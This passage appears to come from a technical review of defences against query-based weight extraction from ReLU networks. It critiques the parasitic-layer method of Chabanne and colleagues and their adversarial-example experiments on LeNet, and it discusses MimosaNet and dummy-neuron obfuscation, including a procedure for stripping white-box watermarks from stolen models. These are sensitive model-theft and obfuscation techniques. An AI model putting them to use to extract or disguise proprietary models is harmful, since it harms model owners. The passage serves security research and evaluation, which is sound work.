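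| h(u) | Kink at | Change in slope | Largest error for u between 0 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(u + b) − b, with b at or above 0 | none | none | 0 |
| ReLU(u − 0.5) + 0.5 | u = 0.5 | from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| u + 0.01·ReLU(u − 1) | u = 1 | from 1 to 1.01 | 0.02 |

In the top row, u + b is never negative, so the inserted ReLU leaves it unchanged and h(u) equals u. The owner could choose any non-negative b without changing the output, so queries can't reveal its value.

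With b = −0.5, the inserted unit switches at u = 0.5. Below that point, h returns 0.5 for every u, so the error reaches 0.5 at u = 0. If z is the weighted sum of the victim's unit, so that u = max(0, z), the two units together compute max(0.5, z), which has one kink, at z = 0.5. The victim's own kink at z = 0 disappears because h is flat there, so an attacker still finds one surface, in a slightly different place.

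The function in the bottom row keeps the kink at z = 0 and adds another at z = 1, where the slope changes by only 0.01. Over a step of one millionth, that change alters the result by 10<sup>−8</sup>. An attacker can still measure this difference with 64-bit numbers, but 32-bit rounding would hide it unless the attacker took longer steps.

A sharp kink forces a large error only if it stands alone. Suppose the slope of h changes by s at some point, and h has no other kink within a distance r on either side. Write e for the error h(u) − u. Then

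e(r to the left) + e(r to the right) − 2·e(at the kink) = s·r.

If no error exceeds E, the left-hand side is at most 4E, so E must be at least s·r/4. For a slope change of 1 and an error of at most 0.02, the next kink must be within 0.08. A zigzag with slopes of 0.5 and 1.5, alternating every 0.08, just meets this limit. It has 37 sharp kinks between u = 0 and u = 3, and a single inserted layer needs one unit for each. Owners can therefore combine strong borders with small errors, but doing so requires more units.

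With more than one input, the direction of a new border also matters. The kink at u = 1 lies where the victim's unit outputs 1. If that unit is in the first layer, the new border is parallel to the unit's own border, so the two signatures have the same weights up to scale and differ only in the bias. To produce a border in a new direction, an inserted unit has to combine the outputs of several victim units.

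In the two-input network that illustrated linear regions, unit A computes x, unit B computes y, and the single second-layer unit D feeds the output. An inserted unit E takes A's output plus twice B's output minus 0.8, and adds 1% of the result to A's output before D receives it. Where y is negative, B outputs zero and E's surface is the vertical line x = 0.8. At y = 0 the surface bends and then follows x + 2y = 0.8 up and to the left. An attacker can trace it as far as (0.6, 0.1), where it meets D's surface. Beyond that point D is off, so E has no effect on the output.

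On the slanted stretch, the output's slope changes by 0.01 along x and 0.02 along y. This 1-to-2 ratio matches none of the three original first-layer units. At the point (1, 0), the output changes from 0.5 to 0.502.

### The recipe for parasitic layers

Chabanne and colleagues use training to determine the kinks. They insert a small convolutional network between two layers of the victim. It takes some of the earlier layer's outputs, typically 256, and arranges them in a 16-by-16 square like the pixels of a small grey image. The remaining outputs go straight to the victim's next layer. In the experiments, the selected outputs were usually the layer's first or last 256, though the owner could also pick them at random.

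The square passes through four convolutional layers with 5-by-5 filters. The first three layers have two channels each, so each layer produces two filtered versions of the square. The last layer has one channel, so its 256 outputs replace the original 256 numbers. The filters contain only 50 + 100 + 100 + 50 = 300 weights. If the layers add zeros around the edges to keep every square at its full size, they have 512 + 512 + 512 + 256 = 1,792 ReLU units, each of which could contribute a critical surface.

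The inserted networks are small because of results from Zhang and colleagues. They found that convolutional networks with 128 channels and up to about five layers learn to return any image unchanged after training on a single picture of a 7. Zhang and colleagues also showed that two channels per input channel are enough to reproduce the input exactly, one for the positive parts and one for the negative parts. Chabanne and colleagues train on many more examples, so they use only two channels to save computation.

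The training data consist of 10,000 inputs, each a list of 256 random numbers between 0 and 1. The owner also draws an offset N from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of, for example, 0.2. The target for every input x is x + N, with the same N for all 10,000 examples. The layers learn to imitate this function, which is called the noisy identity. Despite the name, the finished layers contain no randomness. The same query always gets the same answer, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating it and averaging the answers.

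The idea of adding noise inside a network came from He, Rakin and Fan, who in 2019 trained noisy layers together with the rest of the network to make it harder to fool. Chabanne and colleagues train the parasitic layers separately, because retraining the victim network for every new set of layers would take too much computation. An owner can prepare a stock of these layers and choose the offset's size to suit the victim network.

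Training limits the biases of the parasitic layers. In one version the layers have no biases, and in another the Euclidean norm of the biases must stay below 0.05.

An optional extra is batch normalisation, a standard operation that rescales numbers according to their average and spread. Chabanne and colleagues place it between each convolution and its ReLU. It replaces a weighted sum s by

γ·(s − E)/√(V + ε) + β,

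where E and V are the mean and variance of s in the training data, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and training sets γ and β. The aim is to centre the sums around zero, so that the ReLUs switch within the range of ordinary inputs.

The owner also decides where the parasitic layers go. Chabanne and colleagues tried inserting one or several parasitic networks at once, after the victim's first and second convolutional layers and both before and after the activation function. A server could also swap the parasitic networks between queries. Idemia, the company where the three researchers worked, applied for a patent that covers choosing the layer and channels and selecting from a stock of trained networks. According to Prosecution Insights' *Method for Secure Use of a First Neural Network* (2026), a US examiner rejected the application in January 2026, mainly because an earlier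 patent described the central idea. Idemia can still respond to the rejection.

In Chabanne and colleagues' formula, a ReLU follows every convolution, including the last, so the parasitic layers cannot match negative targets. If the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the offset has a standard deviation of 0.2, about 8% of the targets are negative. The closest the layers can get to these is zero, and their output has a kink wherever the last ReLU switches off.

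### Why a plain identity fails

Without the offset, the training target would be the identity itself, which convolutional networks learn easily. Chabanne and colleagues worry that the networks would learn it too well, and in a way that places the new surfaces where the attacker wouldn't encounter them.

Inserted layers can copy their input by using large biases. If the early layers add 10 to every number and the last layer subtracts 10, the sums in between stay positive and no ReLU switches. For a single number u, the layers compute ReLU(u + 10) − 10, which has a kink at u = −10. If the layers come after the victim's ReLU, u is never negative, so no query can reach the kink. If they come before it, an attacker can push u below −10, but the victim's ReLU then outputs zero with or without the inserted layers.

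The new surfaces can also lie almost on top of the old ones. The function ReLU(u − 0.001) + 0.001 shifts the victim's surface in the same way as the example with b = −0.5, but much less. The attacker records the shifted surface, recovers the same weights with a slightly different bias, and gets a copy that is accurate to about 0.001.

Chabanne and colleagues do not show that trained layers behave in either way. Zhang and colleagues prove by explicit construction that an identity is possible, but caution that they saw no evidence that trained networks encode it similarly.

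The offset is meant to make the task harder. The recipe also limits the biases, because a network with free biases could add the offset in the last layer without any new kink. Without biases, an input of all zeros always produces an output of all zeros, whereas the target is N. The layers cannot match the target everywhere, so they learn x + N*(x) instead, where the deviation N* is close to N but depends on the input. Chabanne and colleagues conclude that the new surfaces cannot be shifted copies of the old ones and must therefore cross them.

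That conclusion does not follow, because a filter without a bias has a critical surface among non-negative inputs only if its weights have mixed signs. When u<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>2</sub> are non-negative, u<sub>1</sub> − 0.3u<sub>2</sub> can be positive or negative, but u<sub>1</sub> + 0.3u<sub>2</sub> is never negative, so a ReLU passes it through unchanged. A layer whose filter weights are all non-negative is therefore linear on every input it can receive from a preceding ReLU layer.

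Such layers can also imitate a positive offset fairly well. The average of the 24 neighbours in a 5-by-5 window of random numbers is usually close to 0.5, so a filter that adds one fifth of this average to the central number adds roughly 0.1 without creating kinks. Imitating a negative offset by subtracting one fifth of the average does create kinks, because the sum becomes negative and the ReLU switches whenever the central number is small enough.

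Sharing the filters also makes it hard to give every unit its own offset N<sub>i</sub>, as Chabanne and colleagues' formula does. A convolution applies the same filter and bias at every position, so it cannot give two positions in the middle of the square different offsets unless information reaches them from the edges, where the added zeros mark the boundary. Zhang and colleagues observed that deep convolutional networks memorise a fixed picture by building it up from the edges over many layers, but four small layers have little capacity for this. They may learn something closer to one common shift, and the average of 256 offsets with a standard deviation of 0.2 is typically only about 0.01. Chabanne and colleagues also suggest that layers without biases tend towards the identity without noise.

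The version with small biases has a mathematical loophole. The limit applies to the biases and not to the weights, and a unit with a small bias and small weights has the same surface as one with a large bias and large weights. For example,

100·ReLU(0.01u + 0.03) − 100·ReLU(0.03) = u

for every u above −3. The two biases of 0.03 have a combined size of 0.042, which is within the limit, and the only kink is at −3, out of reach. The two terms fit into the two available channels. Ordinary training may never arrive at such lopsided weights, but the limit alone does not exclude them.

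### What removing the biases does to the geometry

If a ReLU network has no biases, multiplying its input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. This property is called positive homogeneity. It holds because each layer's weighted sums are multiplied by c, and the ReLU preserves that factor.

So if a unit's sum is zero at one point, it is zero along the entire ray from the origin through that point. In the space of the parasitic layers' inputs, every critical surface of those layers is therefore a cone that starts at the origin, where all 256 selected outputs are zero. The victim's own weights and biases bend and move these cones in the space of the victim's inputs.

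Suppose an inserted unit in the two-input network has no bias and takes A's output minus half of B's. Where x and y are both positive, its surface is the ray x = y/2, which starts at (0, 0), where A's and B's lines cross. Where x and y are both negative, A and B are off, so the sum is zero throughout. The critical set there is the entire quadrant instead of a line, although the output has no kink inside it.

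Lines that all pass through one point also create fewer regions. Ten such lines divide a plane into 20 pieces, compared with 56 for ten lines in general position. The numbers are far larger in 256 dimensions, but each layer still produces fewer regions without biases than it could with them.

Because the parasitic layers are homogeneous, their error in approximating the identity grows in proportion to the input. If they are off by 0.1 at one input, they are off by 1 when that input is multiplied by ten. They are trained on random inputs that never exceed 1 and are almost never exactly zero, but the outputs of a victim's ReLU layer have no upper limit and many of them are usually zero. Low error in training is therefore weak evidence of low error inside a particular victim.

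A parasitic network "without biases" does have biases in effect if it uses batch normalisation. After training, E and V are fixed numbers, so batch normalisation gives each channel a new scale and a new bias. Suppose a unit's sum s has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and γ = 1 and β = 0. The normalised value is 2s − 4, so the ReLU switches at s = 2, in the middle of the training data, instead of at s = 0. The surfaces generally no longer pass through the origin, and the output no longer scales with the input.

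Training can undo this shift, since it also sets γ and β. With γ = 0.5 and β = 2, the normalised value is s again and the switching point returns to zero. Chen and colleagues choose the scale and shift this way to insert an identity into networks with batch normalisation. Chabanne and colleagues do not say whether their limit on biases also applies to β. Batch normalisation may make the new surfaces more likely to lie among ordinary inputs, but it does not guarantee it.

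### Do the new units have surfaces of their own?

An inserted unit adds nothing to the attacker's work if its surface coincides with an existing one. Chabanne and colleagues argue that this almost never happens. They consider a single convolutional layer with n × n inputs and n × n outputs. It adds at most n × n surfaces, and fewer if some units share one.

The proof covers a layer inserted directly after the victim's first layer. It assumes that the weight vectors of the first-layer units are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. Any chosen values of the first-layer sums can then be produced by some input, which makes it possible to test whether two surfaces coincide.

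A first-layer unit i and an inserted unit j can be compared at an input on i's surface, where i's sum is zero. If one other first-layer output in j's window equals 1 and the rest are zero, j's sum is the filter weight for that output's position plus the bias. If the two surfaces were the same, this sum would be zero, so the weight would equal minus the bias. The same argument applies to each position in the window except i's, so the surfaces can coincide only if every filter weight, apart from the one that multiplies i's output, equals minus the bias. This is very unlikely to happen by chance.

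The exception matters, however, because the exact identity filter has this property. Its bias and all its weights except the central one are zero. A filter that training has pushed towards the identity may come close to having the property too. In that case, the proof still shows that the two surfaces are different, but they may be so close together that an attacker mistakes them for one.

Two inserted units in the same layer have different windows, so some first-layer output feeds unit i but not unit j. If we move from a point on j's surface to an input that raises only this output, unit j's sum stays zero, while unit i's sum changes as long as the filter weight for that position is not zero. So at one of the two points, j is critical and i is not.

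This method doesn't work at deeper positions, because the outputs of a second or third layer depend on each other in complicated ways and can't be set one at a time. According to Chabanne and colleagues, two units can share a surface only if a weighted sum of the differences between their windows is zero at every point of that surface. They call this very unlikely but do not rule it out.

The paper's parasitic networks have four layers, so even when one is inserted after the victim's first layer, the proof directly covers only the first of those four. In the main experiment of the paper's 2020 version, all the single parasitic networks came after the victim's second convolutional layer, where the proof does not apply. The assumption of independent weights can also fail at the first layer of an image network. Two 5-by-5 filters on a 28-by-28 image produce 1,152 outputs from 784 pixels, so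 at most 784 of the outputs' weight lists can be independent.

General theory offers some support for the unproved part. In *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness*, Grigsby and Lindsey (2020) proved that almost all fully connected ReLU networks are "generic" and "transversal". Roughly, the hyperplanes of each layer are in general position, and each unit's surface cuts cleanly through the regions that earlier layers create. Accidental overlap between layers is therefore exceptional. But "almost all" allows exceptions that have zero volume in the space of all weights, and networks with shared filters or without biases form such a set. The inserted unit in the earlier example, whose sum was zero on an entire quadrant, is the kind of degenerate case that the theorem excludes.

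Even a complete proof that all the surfaces differ would not settle the main question of how many an attacker can detect, because a distinct surface can still be invisible, out of reach or too faint to measure. Chabanne and colleagues give an upper limit on the number of new surfaces per layer, but no lower limit on the number an attacker can detect. They also don't bound the number of new linear regions.

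The number of linear regions that the inserted layers add can vary widely. If every parasitic filter has only non-negative weights and no bias, the layers add no regions when they follow a ReLU. If the 1,792 inserted units instead behaved like units in a randomly initialised network, Hanin and Rolnick's estimate of N²/2 regions for N units in a flat two-dimensional slice of the input space would give a victim network with 1,000 units about 500,000 regions before the insertion and 3.9 million after it. Layers that training has pushed towards an identity could fall anywhere between these extremes, and we would have to count the kinks in an actual protected network to find out where.

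## What did the experiments with inserted layers measure?

Chabanne and colleagues measured how accurately their protected networks classified handwritten digits, and how often inputs designed to fool the original network failed to fool the protected one. They did not count the kinks in the protected networks, but treated the second measurement as a sign that the inserted layers had changed the borders between linear regions.

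### The victim and the yardstick

Chabanne and colleagues ran their experiments on LeNet, a small convolutional network from 1998 for reading handwritten digits. They used one version that classified 98.78% of MNIST digits correctly and another, with batch normalisation after its convolutional layers, that reached 99.11%.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. Chabanne and colleagues made theirs with the fast gradient sign method, which turns an image x into

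x + ε·sign(∇L).

Here L is the loss, which training is meant to reduce. It is high when the network gives the correct digit a low score. The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss changes with each pixel. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so each pixel gets brighter or darker, whichever increases the loss, by the same small amount ε.

For each of the first 200 MNIST images, they started with ε = 0.05 and raised it in steps of 0.05 until the original network gave a wrong answer. They then showed the altered images to the protected network and measured the percentage that no longer fooled it. They did not count an example if the protected network also got it wrong but chose a different wrong digit.

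The researchers reason that an adversarial attack finds the shortest path from one class to another, and that this path depends on how the critical surfaces divide the input space. So if the old adversarial examples stop working, the division must have changed.

### Accuracy against broken examples

In most experiments, a parasitic network replaced 256 outputs of LeNet's second convolutional layer, with an offset whose standard deviation was 0.2. In twelve settings with a single parasitic network at that layer, between 12% and 39% of the adversarial examples stopped working. Accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the original in ten of the twelve settings and rose slightly in five. The lowest accuracy was 96.64%, about 2.5 percentage points below the original.

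The two large losses occurred when parasitic layers without batch normalisation came before the victim's normalisation and activation. The sums at that point can be negative, but the parasitic layers were trained only on numbers between 0 and 1. This may explain the losses, although parasitic layers with batch normalisation caused almost no loss in the same place.

The 2021 conference version adds twelve settings in which the parasitic layers act on every output of the first convolutional layer. With offsets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the share of broken examples ranged from 9% to 52%, and accuracy ranged from 99.18% down to 93.33%. Chabanne and colleagues also combined several parasitic networks at the second layer, which broke 25.5% to 43% of the examples, with accuracy between 98.89% and 99.19%.

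The table gives a selection of results for the victim with batch normalisation, whose original accuracy was 99.11%. "Normalised" refers to the parasitic layers.

| Parasitic layers | Offset | Accuracy | Broken examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| second layer, after activation, normalised, no biases | 0.2 | 99.15% | 12% |
| second layer, before activation, not normalised, no biases | 0.2 | 98.13% | 39% |
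| second layer, before activation, not normalised, small biases | 0.2 | 96.64% | 37.5% |
| whole first layer, normalised, no biases | 0.1 | 99.11% | 9% |
| whole first layer, normalised, no biases | 0.2 | 99.09% | 34% |
| whole first layer, normalised, small biases | 0.1 | 93.58% | 48% |
| whole first layer, not normalised, no biases | 0.3 | 93.33% | 52% |
| at least three networks at the second layer | 0.2 | 98.89% | 43% |

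The size of the offset did not reliably predict the loss of accuracy. For normalised layers with small biases on the whole first layer, accuracy fell to 93.58% with an offset of 0.1, but was 99.05% with 0.2 and 97.55% with 0.3. The training of the parasitic layers may have gone better in some runs than in others, but Chabanne and colleagues give only one figure per setting and no spread over repeated trainings.

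They conclude that a small offset on a whole layer seems to work better than a larger one on part of a layer. Their figures support this only for parasitic layers with small biases. With those biases, an offset of 0.1 on the whole first layer broke 46.5% and 48% of the examples, compared with 17% and 17.5% for an offset of 0.2 applied after the activation to part of the second layer. But one of the two first-layer networks lost more than five points of accuracy. Without biases, the results hardly differ, at 9% and 16.5% for the first layer and 12% and 14% for the second. The comparison also changes both the layer and the portion of it that is offset.

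Chabanne and colleagues close their results by saying that adding a parasitic network to the first layer had almost no impact on accuracy or on the share of broken examples. This is harder to reconcile with their data, since their first-layer figures include the highest share of broken examples and the lowest accuracy in the paper. A few paragraphs earlier, they also call this strategy the more interesting one. Their 2020 preprint already contained the remark but not the first-layer figures, so they probably carried the sentence over. It may refer to smaller parasitic networks on part of the first layer, for which they give no numbers.

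### Fragile examples

Chabanne and colleagues chose ε in a way that puts every adversarial example close to a class border, where the network's answer changes from one digit to another. The method computes the gradient once, at the original image, so all the altered versions of that image lie on one straight line. If the network first fails at ε = 0.35, it was still right at 0.30, so the line crosses the border between those two values.

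Suppose a network chooses between two digits, and the correct one leads by 4 points on the original image. If the altered versions stay within one linear region and the lead falls by 12 points per unit of ε, the correct digit still leads by 0.4 at ε = 0.30, but the wrong digit leads by 0.2 at ε = 0.35. If a change to the network then raises the correct digit's lead by 0.3 everywhere, the adversarial example at ε = 0.35 stops working, while the original image keeps its label with a lead of 4.3. A change can have this effect without adding any linear regions.

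Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, measured this fragility on another LeNet trained on MNIST. Without adding any units, they replaced 1% of its weights with random numbers drawn to match the mean and spread of each layer's weights. They made 500 such networks, keeping only those that retained at least 90% of the original accuracy. On average, the altered networks changed the label of 48% of the examples made with the fast gradient sign method, but of only 0.6% of normal images. The difference was large enough for Wang and colleagues to use it to detect adversarial inputs.

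The 48% that Wang and colleagues report is not directly comparable with the shares that Chabanne and colleagues report, because Wang and colleagues counted every change of label, including a change from one wrong digit to another, and used a fixed ε of 0.35 instead of stopping at the first success. They attribute the fragility to closeness to the class border, but this does not explain why only 14% of examples from another attack, designed to keep the alteration as small as possible, changed label. Still, their experiment shows that slightly moving a network's existing borders, without adding new ones, can break a large share of adversarial examples.

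There is a more basic problem, which follows from the function that the parasitic layers are supposed to imitate. Suppose they learned the noisy identity perfectly and turned every input u into u + N. If the next layer has weights A and biases b, it would then compute

A(u + N) + b = Au + (AN + b).

This is the same layer with different biases. An attacker could extract the protected network as easily as the original, because it would behave like a network with the same units and no extra layers. But its class borders would generally have moved, so some adversarial examples would stop working. By that measure, the layer would count as a success, even though Chabanne and colleagues limited the biases to avoid this case.

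They argue that accuracy fell too little to account for the many broken examples in the networks with small biases, and infer that the inserted layers changed the slopes of the surfaces as well as shifting them. But in the two-digit example above, a shift alone breaks the adversarial example without affecting the normal image. They could have tested their inference by adding only the offset to LeNet, without inserted units, and measuring how many examples broke. They report neither this control nor one with parasitic layers trained on the plain identity, so their data don't show whether the offset makes the new surfaces easier to detect.

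The results suggest that the measure mostly tracks how strongly the inserted layers disturb the outputs. For the victim with batch normalisation, the paper lists 20 settings with a single parasitic network. Between 9% and 34% of the examples broke in the eleven settings where accuracy stayed at 99% or above, and 37.5% to 52% broke in the nine where it fell below 99%. Combinations of several networks fit this pattern less well, since one of them broke 38.5% of the examples at an accuracy of 99.03%. New regions may have contributed to the disturbance, but the figures don't separate their effect from that of a plain shift.

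### Same regions, different answers

Chabanne and colleagues also claim the converse, that two networks which divide the input space in the same way have the same adversarial examples. An example with a single input shows that this is false. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) − 0.5 and chooses class 1 if the result is positive and class 0 otherwise. Its only kink is at x = 0, and its class border is at x = 0.5. Changing the constant from 0.5 to 0.7 moves the class border to 0.7 but leaves the kink at 0. If class 0 is correct for the input 0.4, an attacker who raises the input to 0.6 fools the first network but not the second, although their linear regions are identical.

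The claim fails because class borders and region borders are different. A class border lies where two scores are equal, which can be inside a linear region. In a larger network, retraining only the last layer could change any number of predictions without changing which hidden units are on or off at any input.

The measure can also miss linear regions. Adding 0.01·ReLU(x − 1) to the first network creates a kink at x = 1 but leaves the class border at 0.5. The share of adversarial examples that stop working would be zero, even though an attacker with precise outputs could find the new kink. The share alone therefore doesn't prove that the inserted layers worked or failed.

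### How precise are the percentages?

With 200 images, a share of 12% means 24 broken examples. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96·√(0.12 × 0.88 / 200) ≈ 0.045,

or about 4.5 percentage points either way. For a share of 43% it is almost 7 points. Differences such as 12% against 14%, which come down to four images, therefore mean little. Because every setting used the same 200 images, comparisons between settings may be somewhat firmer than these margins suggest. On the other hand, the margins leave out the variation between one training of the parasitic layers and the next, which could be larger.

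The small gains in accuracy call for the same caution. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so the best result, a rise from 99.11% to 99.24%, is 13 more correct answers. That gain of 0.13 points is smaller than the margin of error on 99.11%, which is about 0.18 points. The experiments do support the more modest claim that parasitic layers can leave LeNet's accuracy on digits almost unchanged, since this happened in many settings.

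### Experiments that are still missing

Chabanne and colleagues did not run an extraction attack against a protected network, and they did not count linear regions or critical surfaces. Their experiments therefore provide no direct evidence of how many queries or how much computation an attacker would need. They tested only the two versions of LeNet as victims, and only on MNIST.

Attacking LeNet would have been difficult at the time because the 2020 attack by Carlini and colleagues had succeeded only on small fully connected networks. It might well have failed even on an unprotected LeNet. Attacking a smaller network would have avoided this problem. In the 2021 version, Chabanne and colleagues list implementing such attacks as future work, along with extending their proofs to measure how much information a protected network discloses.

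Their later work turned to other attacks. *Parasite* (2022) changes the parasitic network at the victim network's input from run to run, to protect against attackers who measure a chip's electromagnetic emissions. It tests this defence in simulation. Guiga's thesis, *Software protections for artificial neural networks*, covers both defences. For attacks through queries, it still measures the change in adversarial examples, and the two simulated attacks it describes use side channels. The thesis also builds on the observation that parasitic models affect adversarial examples to develop a separate defence against such examples, using autoencoders (networks trained to reproduce their input). *Dynamic Autoencoders Against Adversarial Attacks* (2023), by Chabanne, Despiegel and colleagues, also covers this defence.

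No one else appears to have published a test of the original parasitic layers against an extraction attack either. As late as November 2026, Wu and colleagues described the 2025 method Train to Defend as the first dedicated defence against cryptanalytic extraction, and their review of other defences does not mention parasitic layers.

### What a decisive experiment would report

An owner could fill part of the gap without running an attack. Because the owner knows all the weights, a program can follow random lines through the input space and record every point where a ReLU switches and how much the output's slope changes there. Doing this before and after the insertion would show how many new kinks an attacker could reach, and how many are large enough to measure with 64-bit, 32-bit or 16-bit numbers. It would also show how many are so close to an old kink that an attacker would probably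 mistake the two for one.

A test with a real attack first requires a victim network that the attacker can extract when it is unprotected. The 2020 attack is a poor choice. *Navigating the Deep* reports that it recovered signatures only in very shallow networks, and a parasitic network adds four layers. The attack might therefore fail merely because of the added depth, which would make the defence look stronger than it is.

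In *Model Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks with Max-Pooling*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2026) report accurate weight extraction from convolutional networks in practice, so a better test, run directly on a network like LeNet, now looks feasible. (Max-pooling keeps only the largest number in each small window of a layer's outputs.) *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) covers convolutional networks whose architecture the attacker does not know, which is the closest situation to an owner inserting layers in secret.

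The test should compare the protected victim with two other networks as well as the unprotected victim. The first would have parasitic layers trained on the identity function without the offset, to show whether the offset makes any difference. The second would be an ordinary network with the same number and type of layers, all trained together on the digits, to show whether parasitic layers are harder to extract than other layers of the same size. If the protected victim and the ordinary network both take ten times as many queries to extract as the original LeNet, the added protection comes only from the extra depth.

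The choice of attacker matters at least as much, and Wu and colleagues' experiments on Train to Defend are a useful model. The existing attack recovered none of the first layer's signatures on six protected networks. Wu and colleagues found that it failed at grouping observations by unit, and they changed only the rule for that step. The modified attack recovered every first-layer signature in all six networks, with a relative error of at most about 2 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. They conclude that a defence can stop an unchanged attack without resisting an adaptive one, meaning an attack adjusted by someone who knows which defence is in use.

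An adaptive attacker would know how the parasitic layers are made and could exploit the inserted function's closeness to an identity. Experimenters should report the number of queries, the computing time and the relative error of the recovered weights for every version of the network, under both the unchanged and the adaptive attack. Results for layers made the same way can vary as much as they did on LeNet's first layer, so each figure should come from several independently trained parasitic networks. If an attack runs out of time, the report should identify the step it did not finish, because a timeout could be due to either a fundamental obstacle or the way the attack was programmed.

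An attacker might recover the original weights and discard the parasitic layers, or might copy the whole protected network, including those layers. Either way, the attacker gets a working network. If the experiment tested only whether the original weights were recovered, it would count the second case as a successful defence, so the report should also give the largest difference between the copy's outputs and the protected network's, on both random inputs and digits.

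## What other changes to the architecture have been proposed?

Several other methods add units or layers to a finished network, but most of them protect it from attackers who have more than query access. Some disguise the weights from an attacker who already has the network's file. Others hide the number and sizes of the layers from an attacker who measures the hardware, or hide the weights' location in memory from one who wants to corrupt them. These methods can work without changing any outputs, because they change the file, the measurements or the memory. An attacker who sees only the outputs would then notice no difference. Methods that vary the network from one run to the next do change the outputs, so they could also hinder attacks that use queries.

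### A pair of units that cancels out

The basic building block of the exact methods is a group of units whose contributions add up to zero. In the two-unit network that illustrated the attack, P computes 2x + y − 4, Q computes x − 3y + 1, and the network returns three times P's output plus twice Q's output plus 5. Suppose the owner adds two more units:

- R computes x + y − 3 and feeds the output with weight 7,
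- S computes 2x + 2y − 6 and feeds the output with weight −3.5.

S outputs exactly twice as much as R at every input, so their contributions always cancel. Both units switch on at the line x + y = 3. An attacker who searches along y = 0 crosses that line at x = 3.

| x (with y = 0) | P, Q and the constant | R | S | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 18.2 | 0 | 0 | 18.2 |
| 3.0 | 19.0 | 0 | 0 | 19.0 |
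| 3.1 | 19.8 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 19.8 |

The output rises by 0.8 on each side of the line, so the slope is 8 before and after it. In the formula for the jump in the gradient, R contributes 7 · (1, 1) = (7, 7) and S contributes −3.5 · (2, 2) = (−7, −7), so the jump is zero. The file now contains four hidden units and three critical surfaces, but the third surface cannot be found by querying.

Rounding can make this slightly less exact. If R and S contributed a billion each, with opposite signs, adding them up could lose anything smaller than about 10<sup>−7</sup>, the distance between neighbouring 64-bit numbers of that size. A slope measured over a step of one millionth would then be off by about 0.1. An owner could get the same effect more simply by rounding the outputs.

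### Disguises for someone who holds the file

*MIMOSANET* (Szentannai, Al-Afandi and Horváth, 2019) proposes a way for owners to distribute a network freely, for example inside devices, and still recognise a stolen copy by its weights. An ordinary network keeps its accuracy when its weights change slightly, so a thief can disguise a stolen copy by adding a little noise to the weights or training the network a little further. MimosaNet makes the network so sensitive that these changes ruin its accuracy.

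The method first splits units, replacing one that outputs N with two that output αN and (1 − α)N, for some α between 0 and 1. The new units' outgoing weights only have to preserve the total contribution to the next layer, so the owner can choose weights that are very large and of opposite sign.

Suppose the old outgoing weight was 5 and α is 0.001. Outgoing weights of 1,004,000 and −1,000 give

0.001 · 1,004,000 − 0.999 · 1,000 = 1,004 − 999 = 5.

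If a thief changes the second weight by 1%, from −1,000 to −1,010, the total falls from 5 to about −5. In a small test network, Szentannai and colleagues obtained outgoing weights of about 4,200 and −5,400. When they added 1% noise to all the weights, the variances of the two outputs for one input were 6 and 8 in the original network and 476 and 768 in the transformed one.

A thief could still look for the split units and merge them. The second step therefore adds "deceptive" neurons, which are cancelling pairs like R and S, and splits units further to hide which ones belong together.

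Szentannai and colleagues tried this on a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 32 units and an accuracy of 98.4%. Adding 5% noise to the original network's weights lowered its accuracy by at most 0.2%. With the extra units, accuracy began to fall at a relative noise of about 10<sup>−7</sup>, and noise of less than 1% reduced it to 10%, the same as guessing. This sensitivity also limits how the owner can store the weights. Storing a weight as a 32-bit number can change it by up to 6 × 10<sup>−8</sup> of its value, which is just below the level at which accuracy began to fall, and rounding to 16 bits would probably make the network useless.

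The paper also reports resistance to distillation. Networks trained to imitate the transformed network reached at most 71% accuracy when it had 9 extra units and 17% when it had 18. But the imitators had to reproduce selected hidden layers, where the deceptive neurons are active. Someone who trains an imitator on the final outputs gets the same data from MimosaNet as from the original, because the two networks compute the same function. An attacker who extracts weights through queries also gets the same data, and sees the two halves of a split unit as one.

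Four years later, Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, used very similar constructions to help a thief make a white-box watermark unreadable without damaging the network. A white-box watermark is a secret message that the owner embeds in a network's weights or internal activity and later reads out of a suspected copy, for example after a court orders access to the file.

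The paper calls added units that leave every output unchanged dummy neurons. The simplest kind has only zeros as incoming or outgoing weights, but an inspector can spot those immediately. Yan and colleagues therefore propose two better-disguised constructions:

- **NeuronClique** adds two or more units with identical incoming weights, and outgoing weights that sum to zero.
- **NeuronSplit** replaces a unit with several units that share its incoming weights, and whose outgoing weights sum to the original ones.

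The thief then rescales the units, shuffles them among the real ones and enlarges the convolution filters. Working from the last hidden layer back to the first disguises the dummy neurons further. Each new group connects to the dummy neurons already in the next layer through different random weights, so those neurons no longer have matching incoming weights.

Yan and colleagues tested the attack on nine published watermarking schemes. Most of the verification programs could not run because they require a layer of a fixed size. Even after the researchers trimmed the layers back to that size, the watermark messages were still mostly unreadable. Adding fewer than 5% dummy neurons was enough in most cases, and the networks performed exactly as before.

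The paper also describes how to remove dummy neurons. Starting with the first hidden layer, a program makes one pass through each layer. It scales every unit's incoming weights to the same length and groups the units whose scaled weights match. It then merges each group into a single unit, adds up the outgoing weights, adjusting for the scaling, and deletes the unit if the total is zero. For R and S, with biases included, (2, 2, −6) is twice (1, 1, −3), so the program merges them. Their combined outgoing weight is 7 − 2 · 3.5 = 0, so both units are removed.

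The merging program should also find the split and deceptive units in MimosaNet, because their incoming weights are proportional. Szentannai and colleagues argue that a thief would have to try exponentially many combinations of units to find the deceptive ones, but the program should not need to try any.

A more careful owner could avoid proportional weights. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, six units that apply ReLU to a, −a, b, −b, a + b and −(a + b) can contribute a + b − (a + b) = 0 in total. To find these units, a program would have to look for opposite weights as well as proportional ones. Queries still don't reveal them, because the kinks in each opposite pair cancel.

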